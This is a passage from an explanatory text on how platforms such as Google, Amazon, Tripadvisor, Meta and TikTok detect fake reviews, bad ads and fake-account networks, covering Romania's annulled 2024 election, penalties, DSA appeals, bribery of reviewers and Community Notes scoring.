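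Google's solution was to divide the ads before sampling them, first by language and then into new ads, recently blocked ads and all others. Within each category, the software grouped ads by the models' combined score, so Google could choose how many ads from each group experts would check. Ads with middling scores were useful for training, and high-scoring ads that were still running were likely to include some that the software should have blocked. Checking a few recently blocked ads can also reveal honest advertisers whom the software blocked by mistake.

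Within a group, the software favoured ads with many views but could still pick others. It divided each ad's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1, then picked the ads with the highest results, up to the number the experts had time to review.

| Views | Random number | Priority | Chosen? | Views it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 12,500 | Yes | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 556 | No | – |
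| 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | Yes | 556 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 | No | – |

The highest priority among the rejected ads is 556. Each chosen ad counts for its own views or 556, whichever is larger. If an expert finds that the 200-view ad is fraudulent, Google counts 556 bad views, which partly makes up for the ads nobody checked. The estimated total is 10,556 views, and the true total is 10,800. Over many random draws, such errors cancel out.

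Sculley and colleagues report that this method increased the effective impact of the experts by 50% compared with taking separate samples for different purposes, although they don't explain how they measured impact. It also produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster, at no extra cost.

### Learning a new scheme from a few dozen labels

When experts noticed a new type of bad ad, Google had almost no examples to train a model on. It used active learning, in which the software chooses the examples that a person labels next. Suppose an expert finds several ads for "free" ringtones that secretly sign people up for a subscription. Engineers train a rough model on these, and the software then shows the expert the ads the model is least certain about. Labeling an ad that the model already scores as 99% likely to be a scam would improve it little. The model is retrained after each batch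 of labels. Sculley and colleagues found that a few dozen labels were often sufficient.

Active learning can fail if a scheme is so rare that the software never comes across an example. If one ad in 10,000 uses the ringtone trick, a random sample of 1,000 ads has only about a 10% chance of including one. Google therefore gave its experts a search tool that combined keywords with filters for many of the measurements its models used, such as page layout, links and account details. An expert could search for "free ringtones" and keep only pages that redirect visitors. Investigators use similar methods to find schemes that nobody has reported.

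Experts could also write their own rules for catching bad ads. The engineers, who had machine learning backgrounds, were surprised by how precise these rules were. The rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's total impact, but Google could put one into use within minutes of discovering a new kind of attack. The software monitored each rule and removed it once it stopped working.

That 4% probably understates the rules' value. In the earlier example, a broker spent $300 on a tactic that earned $100 a day. If a rule blocks the tactic on its first day, the broker loses at least $200, even if a trained model later does nearly all the blocking.

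### Checking the reviewers

Google had hoped to buy cheap labels from crowds of online workers, but in pilot tests the labels were not good enough. The policies were complicated, and many bad ads looked legitimate to untrained people. Google therefore relied on specially trained raters, who cost more.

Senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of the ordinary raters' decisions, and a separate group of senior experts checked those results. This let Google estimate precision and recall for people as well as for software. If a rater calls 100 ads fraudulent and the senior experts disagree about eight, the rater's precision is 92%. Google used something like crowdsourcing for one purpose, running large surveys to learn whether ordinary users saw the ads as its experts did. The two groups' opinions agreed strongly.

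The engineers were assessing their own employer's system, and they altered the scales on their published precision and recall graphs to protect sensitive data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many bad ads got through. The engineers also suggested that involving people makes it harder for attackers to learn about the system by probing it, as in Lowd and Meek's theory. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

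### What review sites report

Review sites now divide the work in much the same way. Amazon blocks a review at once if it is confident the review is fake. If it only suspects that a review is fake, it sends the review to investigators, who look for more evidence. This extra step is useful because many clues are ambiguous. A sudden rush of reviews, for example, might come from a broker or from a successful advertising campaign.

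The travel site Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews in 2024. According to Tripadvisor (2025), software passed 87.8% of them, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators. But staff moderated 4.2 million reviews, or 13.5% of the total, before or after publication. If each review the software sent to moderators is counted once, nearly two-thirds of the staff's cases reached them by other routes, probably including complaints about published reviews. At two minutes each, 4.2 million cases would take 140,000 hours, or a year's work for almost 80 people.

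Trustpilot, where people review companies, relies more on software to remove fake reviews than it used to. In 2020 its software deleted 1.5 million reviews and its staff removed about 650,000, or 30% of the total, according to DIGIT. For 2024, TechInformed reports 4.5 million removals, 90% of them automatic. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that the site received 70 million reviews in 2025 and that software caught more than 90% of the fakes removed. About 450,000 removals in 2024 and up to 780,000 in 2025 were therefore not automatic. The human share of removals has fallen sharply since 2020, but the number of fakes that people remove may not have fallen.

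Yelp, which covers local businesses, says its staff removed 3% of the 21 million reviews it received in 2024 and 11% of the 22 million it received in 2025. Human work may not have grown as much as these figures suggest, because the 2025 figure includes reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed the accounts behind them. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts that year, more than twice as many as in 2024, and about 890,000 of them were fake airline phone-support accounts that its detection systems had identified. Staff could remove many reviews this way without reading each one.

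Yelp also uses separate software to decide which reviews to recommend, and the company doesn't let any employee override those decisions for an individual business. This protects against favouritism and bribery, but it also means staff can't correct the software when it wrongly holds back an honest review.

| Site and year | Reviews received | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | Caught over 90% of 7.8 million fakes removed | No separate figure |
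| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | Rejected 7.3% | Moderated 13.5% |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | Did not recommend 17% | Removed 11%, including through account closures |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | Share of 292 million removals not given | Share not given |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not given | Share of "hundreds of millions" not given | Share not given |

The Google Maps figures come from *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), which credits the removals jointly to software and "expert analysts". Amazon reported blocking over 275 million suspected fakes in 2024 but gave only a vaguer figure, "hundreds of millions", for 2025.

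The rows aren't comparable because Tripadvisor's 13.5% includes reviews that moderators examined and kept, while Yelp's 11% covers only reviews it removed. Yelp's software also holds back reviews that give too little detail, so the 17% is not a count of fakes.

### Have platforms cut human review?

Tripadvisor said in 2025 that many companies were scaling back their trust and safety work, and Yelp has since said much the same about other platforms. Neither named a company or gave a figure, and both were presenting themselves as better than their competitors. The GlobalLogic layoffs affected people who rated Google's AI products, not reviewers who decide individual cases of manipulation.

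None of the five review sites' announcements gives the number of reviewers, so they can't settle the question. Trustpilot's figures show that a falling human share doesn't prove layoffs either. Reviewers can also end up with less time per review without layoffs. Trustpilot received 39 million reviews in 2020 and 70 million in 2025, so a team of the same size would have only a little over half as much time for each one.

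### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a policy and apply it to a case, so it could replace some reviewers. Running one on every case is still expensive, so Google has rationed its use much as it rations experts' time. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, started with 400 million advertising images from a 30-day period. Simpler software picked out images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a record of them, then removed duplicates and took a varied sample, which left 400,000 images for the language model.

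Policy experts wrote the model's instructions and tested different versions on a small set of labelled images. After the model gave its verdicts, the software copied them to nearly identical images, which doubled the number of ads it labelled as violations. Copying saves a lot of work, but it also spreads mistaken verdicts to similar images. The system found roughly twice as many violating ads as an older kind of model, with higher precision. It also helped to remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated the policy.

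The policy concerned sexual content, which is usually visible in the picture. A paid restaurant review may contain the same words as an honest one, so a model that reads only the text has much less evidence to judge by. Amazon uses language models alongside other methods to look for anomalies in data that include a reviewer's history, reports of abuse and whether the seller has bought advertising. Amazon doesn't say how accurate these methods are.

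In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) tested a system on a task closer to manipulation. They built it at Meta to find ads whose claims don't match the page they lead to. One model describes the ad and the page in words. A second model receives only these descriptions and a written policy, and classifies the ad as misleading or not. When the policy changes, engineers can retrain only the second model. People can also check the descriptions, but if the first model leaves out an important detail, the second can't use it.

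The training set had about 120,000 ads, mostly labelled by a larger model, while experts corrected the labels on the 2,000 or so ads in the test set. The main measure was the F1 score for honest ads, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ahmed and colleagues concentrated on honest ads because wrongly blocking them is costly. Their system scored 23.6% higher than a large model given only instructions and no special training. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 0.55 to 0.68 or from 0.75 to 0.93, and those two systems would perform very differently in practice.

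They also trained a version without any real misleading ads, replacing them with honest ads whose descriptions another model had rewritten to be misleading. Its F1 score for misleading ads was within 0.2% of that of the version trained on all the data. A platform could therefore begin enforcing a new policy before it had collected examples of violations. But the invented examples cover only the tricks that the model generated, and an adaptive adversary will look for others. People would still have to find those, and experts would still have to label the test ads.

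Google credits its Gemini models with some of the improvement in its current ad system. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that wrongful suspensions of advertisers fell by 80% in 2025 and that Google's teams acted on more than four times as many user reports as in 2024. Google says this lets its experts concentrate on work that needs human judgement. Without the number of wrongful suspensions, we can't tell whether the 80% fall was from 1,000 to 200 or from a million to 200,000.

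### The fakes nobody caught

Google also says that it caught over 99% of the ads that broke its policies before anyone saw them, but it doesn't explain how it counted the ones it missed. Suppose software blocks 99 bad ads and users later report one more. The platform can truthfully say that it caught 99% of the bad ads it knows about. If another 50 ran without anyone recognising them as bad, it caught only 66% of the total. Google could estimate how many it missed by having experts check a sample of approved ads, as it did in 2011, but the announcement gives no such estimate.

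Trustpilot's 90%, by contrast, is the share of *removed* fakes that software caught, so it doesn't measure how many fakes the site missed. Removals rose from 4.5 million to 7.8 million, but this could be because brokers posted more fakes, the software improved, or Trustpilot lowered its threshold for calling a review fake.

Removal counts can also include genuine opinions. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it believed AI had written them. Becky Foley, who runs its trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake, because ordinary travellers use AI to polish their writing. Tripadvisor bans them anyway so that its reviews don't all sound alike.

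Outsiders can measure some removals. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Reviewflowz, which sells software for managing reviews. Reviewflowz followed 25,895 new reviews in the United States and Europe in August 2026. One-star reviews and reviews by first-time posters were among the most likely to disappear. Google may have been catching fakes, but honest newcomers with a complaint fit both descriptions. Reviewflowz couldn't see reviews that Google blocked before publication or tell whether the deleted ones were fake.

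The study also looked at reviews that name an employee. In April, Google had told businesses not to have their staff ask for these, yet they disappeared only 1.01 times as often as other reviews. A customer might name a waiter out of gratitude or because the waiter asked, and a human reviewer could not tell which from the text any better than a classifier could.

Buying fake reviews avoids this problem, because the buyer knows they are fake. The British consumer group Which? went undercover with review brokers and got fake reviews onto Google, even though Google said its software scanned every review before publication and trained staff also audited them. Reviews from a broker also appeared on Trustpilot, though more slowly. A larger test could estimate recall. If researchers bought 200 reviews from ten brokers and 120 were still online a month later, the site would have caught 40% of them,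 though more reviews might survive from brokers who charge more.

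## Investigators, penalties and appeals

Which? knew exactly which reviews were fake because it had bought them. Investigators at search engines, shops and social platforms seldom know this at the start. They often begin with one odd case that somebody else noticed, in a scheme that no classifier has learned to flag.

### From a tip to a network

Suppose a locksmith complains to a review site that a rival has gained 40 five-star reviews in a week. The classifier passed them all because the reviews are well written and the accounts are two years old. An investigator looks at what else the 40 accounts have reviewed and finds that 25 of them also praised the same dentist in one distant city and the same removal firm in another.

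If one genuine reviewer in 1,000 had reviewed the dentist, one in 1,000 had reviewed the removal firm, and the two were unrelated, only one in a million would have reviewed both. Finding 25 such reviewers among 40 is therefore not a coincidence, but it could have an innocent explanation. An employer that moves its staff between cities might send them to all three firms, so the investigator needs a different kind of evidence.

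A search for everyone who reviewed all three firms finds 300 accounts. Of these, 220 registered with email addresses of the same odd form, logged in from the same few devices and posted within minutes of one another. Each clue alone would be weak, since students in one hall may share a computer, for example, but together they are hard to explain unless somebody is running the accounts. The other 80 accounts have nothing in common except that they reviewed the three firms, so the investigator leaves them alone.

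Real networks leave similar traces. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes leaked documents from a Romanian criminal investigation into more than 20,000 TikTok accounts. Whoever created the accounts used one email service, and every address began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov" followed by five random characters. The computers controlling the accounts had Turkish internet addresses. Software that analyzed only the accounts' comments could not have used either clue.

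The investigator also has to decide when to act. If the review site bans the first 25 accounts immediately, the broker learns which ones the site has found and can change the rest. If the site waits until it has found all 220, the fake reviews keep misleading customers. One compromise is to leave the reviews visible for now but stop counting them in the ranking.

After the removal, engineers can relabel everything the 220 accounts ever posted, which corrects old mistakes in the training data and adds new examples. They can also use the 80 innocent accounts as examples of honest people who look suspicious. But a model trained on this network may learn little beyond one broker's habits. Engineers can check for this by training the model on every known network except one, then counting how many accounts it catches in the one they left out.

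Manipulation networks often return after a platform removes them. In December 2024, TikTok banned 49 accounts from a network it had broken up earlier that year (TikTok, 2024).

### Meta's 49 networks

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for organised campaigns that rely mainly on fake accounts to sway public discussion in pursuit of some strategic aim. The definition depends on who is behind the posts, regardless of whether the posts are true, so it can cover fake accounts that share accurate news. It generally doesn't cover real people who openly agree to share a false story.

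Outsiders can usually see only what deceptive networks post, because platforms keep the records of who viewed it. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Appel, Kim and colleagues used totals from those records to study 49 networks that Meta removed. The networks targeted Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta had classed 13 as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The other 36 were run for profit, and mostly used political posts to draw people to websites where the operators could earn money from their clicks.

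The networks' posts reached about 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, or 15% of the total, and 3 million on Instagram. The financial networks reached more people on Facebook than the political ones, 27.7 million against 15.3 million. Their reach matters for investigators because platforms often dismiss financial operations as ordinary spam, and Meta doesn't always disclose when it removes them, as it does with coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

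Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, but its total audience was 13.4 million, so about nine in ten saw its posts only because somebody outside the network had shared them. A group in Kosovo reached about 10 million people with one hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts. Eight of the networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each.

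The number of fake accounts is a poor guide to a network's influence. Only about 6% of the Facebook users who saw the networks' posts shared them, but their shares produced most of the audience.

Reach can also overstate exposure, since Facebook counts a view when a post is on screen for more than a quarter of a second. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed. Appel and colleagues also looked for effects on knowledge, trust in the election and choice of news, but couldn't tell from the data whether the networks had caused any.

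Researchers tested how much Facebook's ranking contributed to users seeing the networks' posts by giving some users a feed in date order and others a feed without reshared posts. Both groups saw less from the networks, but they also used Facebook less. Too few participants had seen the networks' posts to tell how much of the drop came from the changed feed and how much from lower use.

All the data came from Meta, which decided what counted as a network and which accounts belonged to each one. Appel and colleagues asked repeatedly how Meta did this and got only a limited explanation. They could not study networks that Meta never caught, so the total reach was probably higher.

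### Romania's annulled election

In a survey taken between 15 and 20 November 2024, 6.2% of Romanian voters backed Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate for president. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.9% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after the government declassified intelligence documents about a campaign on TikTok. The case has become the best-known example of a suspected attack on a recommender, but people often conflate what different bodies said about it.

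The intelligence services alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts became much more active two weeks before the vote. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, the documents described each account as using its own internet address to avoid detection, and 797 of them as previously dormant. The documents also suggested links to Russia.

In a late November statement published by Playtech (2024), TikTok said it had found no evidence of foreign influence or of a covert influence operation around the election in the previous several weeks. Over the next six weeks, it reported removing these networks.

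| Reported by TikTok | Accounts | Run from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | 78 | Romania | Georgescu |
| 6 December 2024 | 12 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, a rival candidate |
| 17 December 2024 | 21 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă, a rival candidate, and the PNL party |
| 17 December 2024 | 68 | Moldova | The Social Democratic Party |
| 17 December 2024, enlarged 7 January 2025 | 27,217 | Turkey | The AUR party and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu |

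TikTok first found 4,453 accounts in the last network, then another 22,764 by following their connections. The accounts had about three followers each and posted comments, not videos. TikTok concluded that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but it didn't know who. The network was about as large as the one in the intelligence documents, though this doesn't prove that they were the same. InfoRadar (2025), a publication of Romania's defence ministry, stressed that TikTok removed the network only after the first round.

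Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* reports that the group's researchers sent TikTok a list of suspicious accounts and that TikTok removed 41 of them. A week later, on 3 December, the researchers found another 48 suspicious accounts, several of which had gained thousands of followers within days of opening.

### What later inquiries found

Prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman, with 265 counts of bribing voters, largely through about $880,000 in virtual gifts, which TikTok users can send during live broadcasts and recipients can turn into cash. They also accused him of helping to finance the 20,000 accounts with matching email addresses, which had posted over 2.1 million comments in support of Georgescu. They said a company selling likes and followers had also been involved. Šlerka's newsroom tested the company's website and got 1,000 likes for a cat video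 within ten minutes, for less than €3.

Part of the effort to promote Georgescu needed no fake accounts because it used real influencers, whom a fake-account detector would not have flagged. A public relations agency had hired about 130 small influencers through a marketing platform, for a campaign that Romania's tax authority and journalists traced to the PNL, the party of one of Georgescu's rivals. Somebody changed the hashtags in the influencers' instructions, and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu then appeared under their videos. The agency blames the platform, which denies having promoted any candidate.

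The evidence on Russia is more contested. Šlerka wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence that the intelligence services had suggested. That September Alex Florența, the prosecutor general, said that Russia had orchestrated a large-scale hybrid campaign to influence the vote, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). This was a prosecutor's conclusion, not a court's verdict. Marica reported in *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial* that prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial for complicity in an attempted coup. That charge doesn't depend on what happened to TikTok's rankings.

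Romanians still disagree about the annulment. Prosecutors opened a criminal file on it in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). In November AUR published a report of more than 400 pages attacking the decision. President Nicușor Dan replied that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment. He pointed instead to the campaign's opaque funding and promotion and its abuse of social networks (quoted in Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

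None of this shows that fake accounts changed what TikTok recommended. Šlerka points out that neither the court nor the intelligence documents examined the effect on the algorithm or on votes. Georgescu's following on TikTok grew from about 20,000 to more than 540,000 during November. In one survey, 73% of TikTok users aged 18 to 35 said they had seen content about him often or very often. Bought comments could have started that growth if TikTok's software counted them as real interest. Paid influencers, organised volunteers and voters' anger at the established parties could also have produced it.

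TikTok is probably the only party that can distinguish between these explanations. It could rerun its ranking model on the November logs without the fake accounts' activity and compare the recommendations. The comparison would still miss some of the effect, because the logs also contain real people's reactions to videos they might never have seen otherwise.

### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to consider how fake accounts or automated activity could increase those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures in response. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok's precautions were inadequate. Proof that the Romanian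 campaign worked would not be enough, because the law doesn't require a platform to stop every attack.

The Commission asked TikTok for information five days after the first round of the Romanian election, ordered it to preserve data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The Commission is examining how TikTok handled manipulation of its recommender, and its policies on political advertising and paid political content.

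Two years later the case is still open. In October 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was requesting a considerable amount of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections were now contributing to the inquiry. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) also reports his reminder that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Draghici's *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles* (2026) reported, citing the broadcaster Antena 3 CNN, that the Commission's conclusions were due by the end of the year.

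The Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the repeated recommendation of videos about topics such as sadness and body image, and doesn't mention elections.

Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* reports that researchers found 323 accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before Romania reran its election in May 2025.

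### Manual actions and automatic demotions

Platforms usually remove networks of fake accounts. A search engine can't remove a website from the web, so Google lowers the site's pages in its results or leaves them out. This can happen in two ways, which may look the same to a site owner who sees visits fall.

| | Manual action | Automatic demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A person who has reviewed the site | Ranking or spam software |
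| What the owner hears | A notice naming the problem and the pages affected | Usually nothing |
| How the site recovers | The owner fixes the problem and asks for a review | The owner improves the site and waits for the software to reassess it |

Google sends the notice through Search Console, its free service for site owners. A manual action may cover a few pages or the whole site. The owner has to fix the problem on all the affected pages before asking for reconsideration. Google advises in its help pages that the request explain what was wrong, what the owner changed and what the result was. For bought links, that might mean listing the links, the requests to remove them and the links that remain. A reviewer then lifts or keeps the penalty. The process can take days or weeks, and longer for problems with links.

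Suppose someone buys a gardening site and then receives a manual action from Google for links that the previous owner bought. The new owner can explain this to a reviewer and show which links are gone. If software had demoted the site instead, Google might not have known about the sale, and the owner would have had no reviewer to tell. The owner might also spend months removing links when the site had dropped for another reason, such as a rival improving its pages.

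A site may not return to its old position after Google lifts a penalty. If bought links had raised it from 30th place to third, it should end up near 30th once those links stop counting. The owner may see this as continued punishment, although Google has only removed an advantage the site should never have had.

Manual actions work well against new schemes because a reviewer can apply a written policy to a single case, without waiting for enough examples to train a model. But they are slow and expensive, and a spammer who can replace a website for $20 has little reason to ask for reconsideration. The penalty does the most harm to owners of valuable sites, such as newspapers.

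### Reports from users

Until April 2026, Google said that it didn't use spam reports from the public to take manual action. It now says on its reporting page that it may, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

If a user's report leads to a manual action, Google sends the site owner the exact text of the report, which gives the owner something specific to answer. Google withholds other identifying details, so the report stays anonymous as long as the user doesn't put personal information in the text. A former employee who describes a link-buying scheme in too much detail, for example, could reveal their identity.

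A useful report contains something Google's software can't observe, such as a copy of an email offering to sell links, which gives the reviewer evidence of payment. Just calling a site spam adds little. Google doesn't promise to act on every report, and a reviewer still has to check the claim, partly because competitors can send false reports.

### Taking sellers to court

A broker whose accounts are banned can open more. A court can fine the broker, order the business to stop or, in some countries, send its owner to prison.

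In the best-known criminal case, a court in Lecce, Italy, sentenced the owner of PromoSalento to nine months in prison in 2018 and ordered payment of about €8,000 in costs and damages. The firm had sold packages of fake reviews to hotels and restaurants. Tripadvisor shared evidence from its own investigation and joined the case as a claimant. The account links and posting records that justify a ban can therefore also support a prosecution.

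In Germany, the travel site HolidayCheck sued Fivestar Marketing, a Belize-based company that sells reviews. A Munich court ruled in 2019 that the company must not sell reviews of hotels and holiday homes by people who had never stayed there. Enforcing such an order against a company on another continent is harder than obtaining it.

Lawsuits can also produce evidence. When Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups in 2022 for recruiting fake reviewers, it said it would use information from the case to identify offenders and remove their reviews. A broker's customer list would help an investigator more than months of comparing accounts.

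A lawsuit takes far longer than a ban, so platforms will probably sue only large sellers they can identify. A small broker working under a false name is still more likely to lose some accounts than to be sued.

### The right to a human decision

The DSA gives users of online platforms a way to challenge mistakes. If a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it generally has to tell the user why and say whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20 requires the platform to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and bars it from relying on automation alone.

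The original decision can still be fully automatic. A review site may let software delete 10,000 reviews overnight, as long as staff oversee the handling of any complaints. This focuses human attention on disputed deletions and takes far less work than checking every one. The law doesn't specify how long staff must spend on a case, or require a person to decide each one without software's help.

Some penalties fall outside these rules. A platform needn't give reasons for removing what the DSA calls "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so it doesn't have to explain its methods to spammers. Users can't use these rules to challenge a low position that results from ordinary scoring rather than a breach of the platform's rules. Very small companies are exempt. The complaint rules apply to online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines, so the owner of a website demoted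 by a search engine probably can't rely on them.

A user who loses a complaint can take it to a certified dispute body outside the platform. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Either side can still go to court.

The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Totals that combine manipulation with nudity, hate speech and copyright are little help in judging how platforms handle complaints about fake reviews or bought likes. Google doesn't seem to publish a success rate for reconsideration requests about web spam.

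Even a precise success rate for appeals would be easy to mistake for the share of suspensions that were wrong. Suppose a site suspends 1,000 accounts for manipulation, 100 owners appeal and 40 win. The site reversed 40% of the suspensions that were appealed, but only 4% of all suspensions. The true share of mistakes could be higher than 4%, because some innocent owners don't appeal, and lower than 40%, because innocent owners are more likely to appeal than guilty ones. The site could narrow the range by having experts re-examine 100 of the 900 unchallenged suspensions. If they found five mistakes, the site could estimate that it had made about 45 among the 900, or about 85 in all including the 40 reversed on appeal.

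## How human checks fail and are gamed

Reviewers, including experts who re-examine suspensions, can make honest mistakes. Even a correct decision may come after most people have seen the item. Some reviewers take bribes, and others act in good faith on complaints that a competitor invented.

### Error

Reviewers sometimes flag genuine activity and sometimes miss manipulation. X labelled a genuine user's account as spam, and the consumer group Which? got fake reviews past Google's checks. Operators seldom publish how often reviewers make these mistakes. The rate at which two people disagree about the same case is a rough guide, since at least one of them must be wrong.

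*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports such a comparison. Two of the researchers separately judged whether corrections written for posts on X also applied to posts on Bluesky, another social network. They gave the same answer for 92.8% of 11,900 pairs, but most of the pairs plainly didn't match, and the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. The figures also imply that, among pairs where at least one researcher thought the correction applied, both thought so less than half the time.

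Most items on a review site are honest, so overall agreement between the people who check them would be misleading. Two checkers could agree on 93% of all cases and still disagree about most of the suspicious ones.

### Delay

Community Notes lets X users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X shows a note under the post if the note's ratings meet certain criteria. The notes deal with misleading claims rather than fake signals, but their timing has been measured unusually well.

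Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts got half of their first 36 hours' reposts in an average of 6.25 hours, so most of the sharing was over before the median note appeared. A displayed note reduced later reposts by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note after two hours would have reduced the total by 52.3%.

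Writing notes faster would remove only part of the delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which examined about 30,000 notes on health, found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and the ratings took another 7.2 hours to produce a verdict. Even if AI wrote every note instantly, rating would still take longer than the 6.25 hours in which a typical post gets half its spread.

Many false posts never get a note. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note during Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and that these notes took 46 hours on average to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the 2026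 midterm elections.

### Bribery at Amazon

In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that consultants for independent sellers on Amazon had paid more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors since at least 2017.

In return, the insiders reopened accounts that Amazon had suspended for manipulating reviews. They restored listings for food supplements that had drawn safety complaints and for electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. They approved baseless appeals that they had helped to write. They also suspended competitors' accounts and passed on details of Amazon's algorithms, which the consultants used to flood competitors' listings with fake bad reviews.

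The reinstated sellers and products made more than $100 million in sales, or about $1,000 for every dollar of bribes. Even at a 5% profit margin, that would be about $50 in profit for every dollar of bribes.

By September 2023, judges had sentenced all five defendants who lived in the United States, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Three went to prison, for 10, 18 and 20 months, and two got probation with home confinement. The sixth defendant, a former Amazon support worker in India, was still a fugitive. Prosecutors accused this worker of taking bribes and then recruiting ex-colleagues.

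Amazon fired one of the conspirators, but this didn't stop the scheme. The consultant recruited and bribed more employees, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*.

### Malicious complaints

The same consultant and his partners got a competitor suspended by filing a false intellectual-property complaint. Whoever at Amazon acted on the complaint may have been honest.

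Google sued two people over a much larger scheme of this kind. In its complaint, Google (2023) alleged that they had opened at least 65 accounts and sent thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The pair appeared to be connected to websites selling printed T-shirts, and Google said they wanted to remove competing sellers from its search results.

Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* says the notices led to the removal of "over 100,000 businesses' websites". This wording is probably imprecise, because the complaint counts web addresses and one shop can have thousands. The defendants never appeared in court, so nobody contested Google's evidence. In September 2024 a judge permanently barred them from sending false copyright claims and from opening Google accounts (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,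 *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024).

False complaints work because making one takes much less time than checking one. At five minutes an address, checking 117,000 addresses would take 9,750 hours, or more than five years' work for one person. An operator that removes pages first and checks later saves that time, but the competitor whose pages were removed loses sales in the meantime.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

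An operator can also have a crowd of volunteers do the checking, as X does with Community Notes. Bribing one volunteer would achieve little, but a few people with many accounts can pretend to be a crowd. They could easily swing a simple majority vote, so X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X uses matrix factorisation to estimate who usually disagrees, with a formula much like the one for film ratings. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the predicted rating of note n by user u is

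r̂(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

As before, μ is the overall average and i(u) is the rater's leniency. Each rater has a single number for outlook, f(u), instead of a list of tastes, and f(n) is the note's slant. In practice, f(u) mostly reflects politics. The note's score, i(n), is high only when lenient raters or a shared outlook can't explain the note's support. A note generally needs a score above 0.40 to appear.

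With the raters' numbers fixed, finding a note's score amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' outlook. The score is the line's height at an outlook of zero, minus μ and the raters' leniency. In the table, half the raters have an outlook of −0.5 and half +0.5, and μ and leniency add up to 0.3. The table leaves out the penalties on large values.

| Note | Average rating at −0.5 | Average rating at +0.5 | Height at zero | Score | Shown? |
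|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side loves it, the other rejects it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Both sides mostly like it | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
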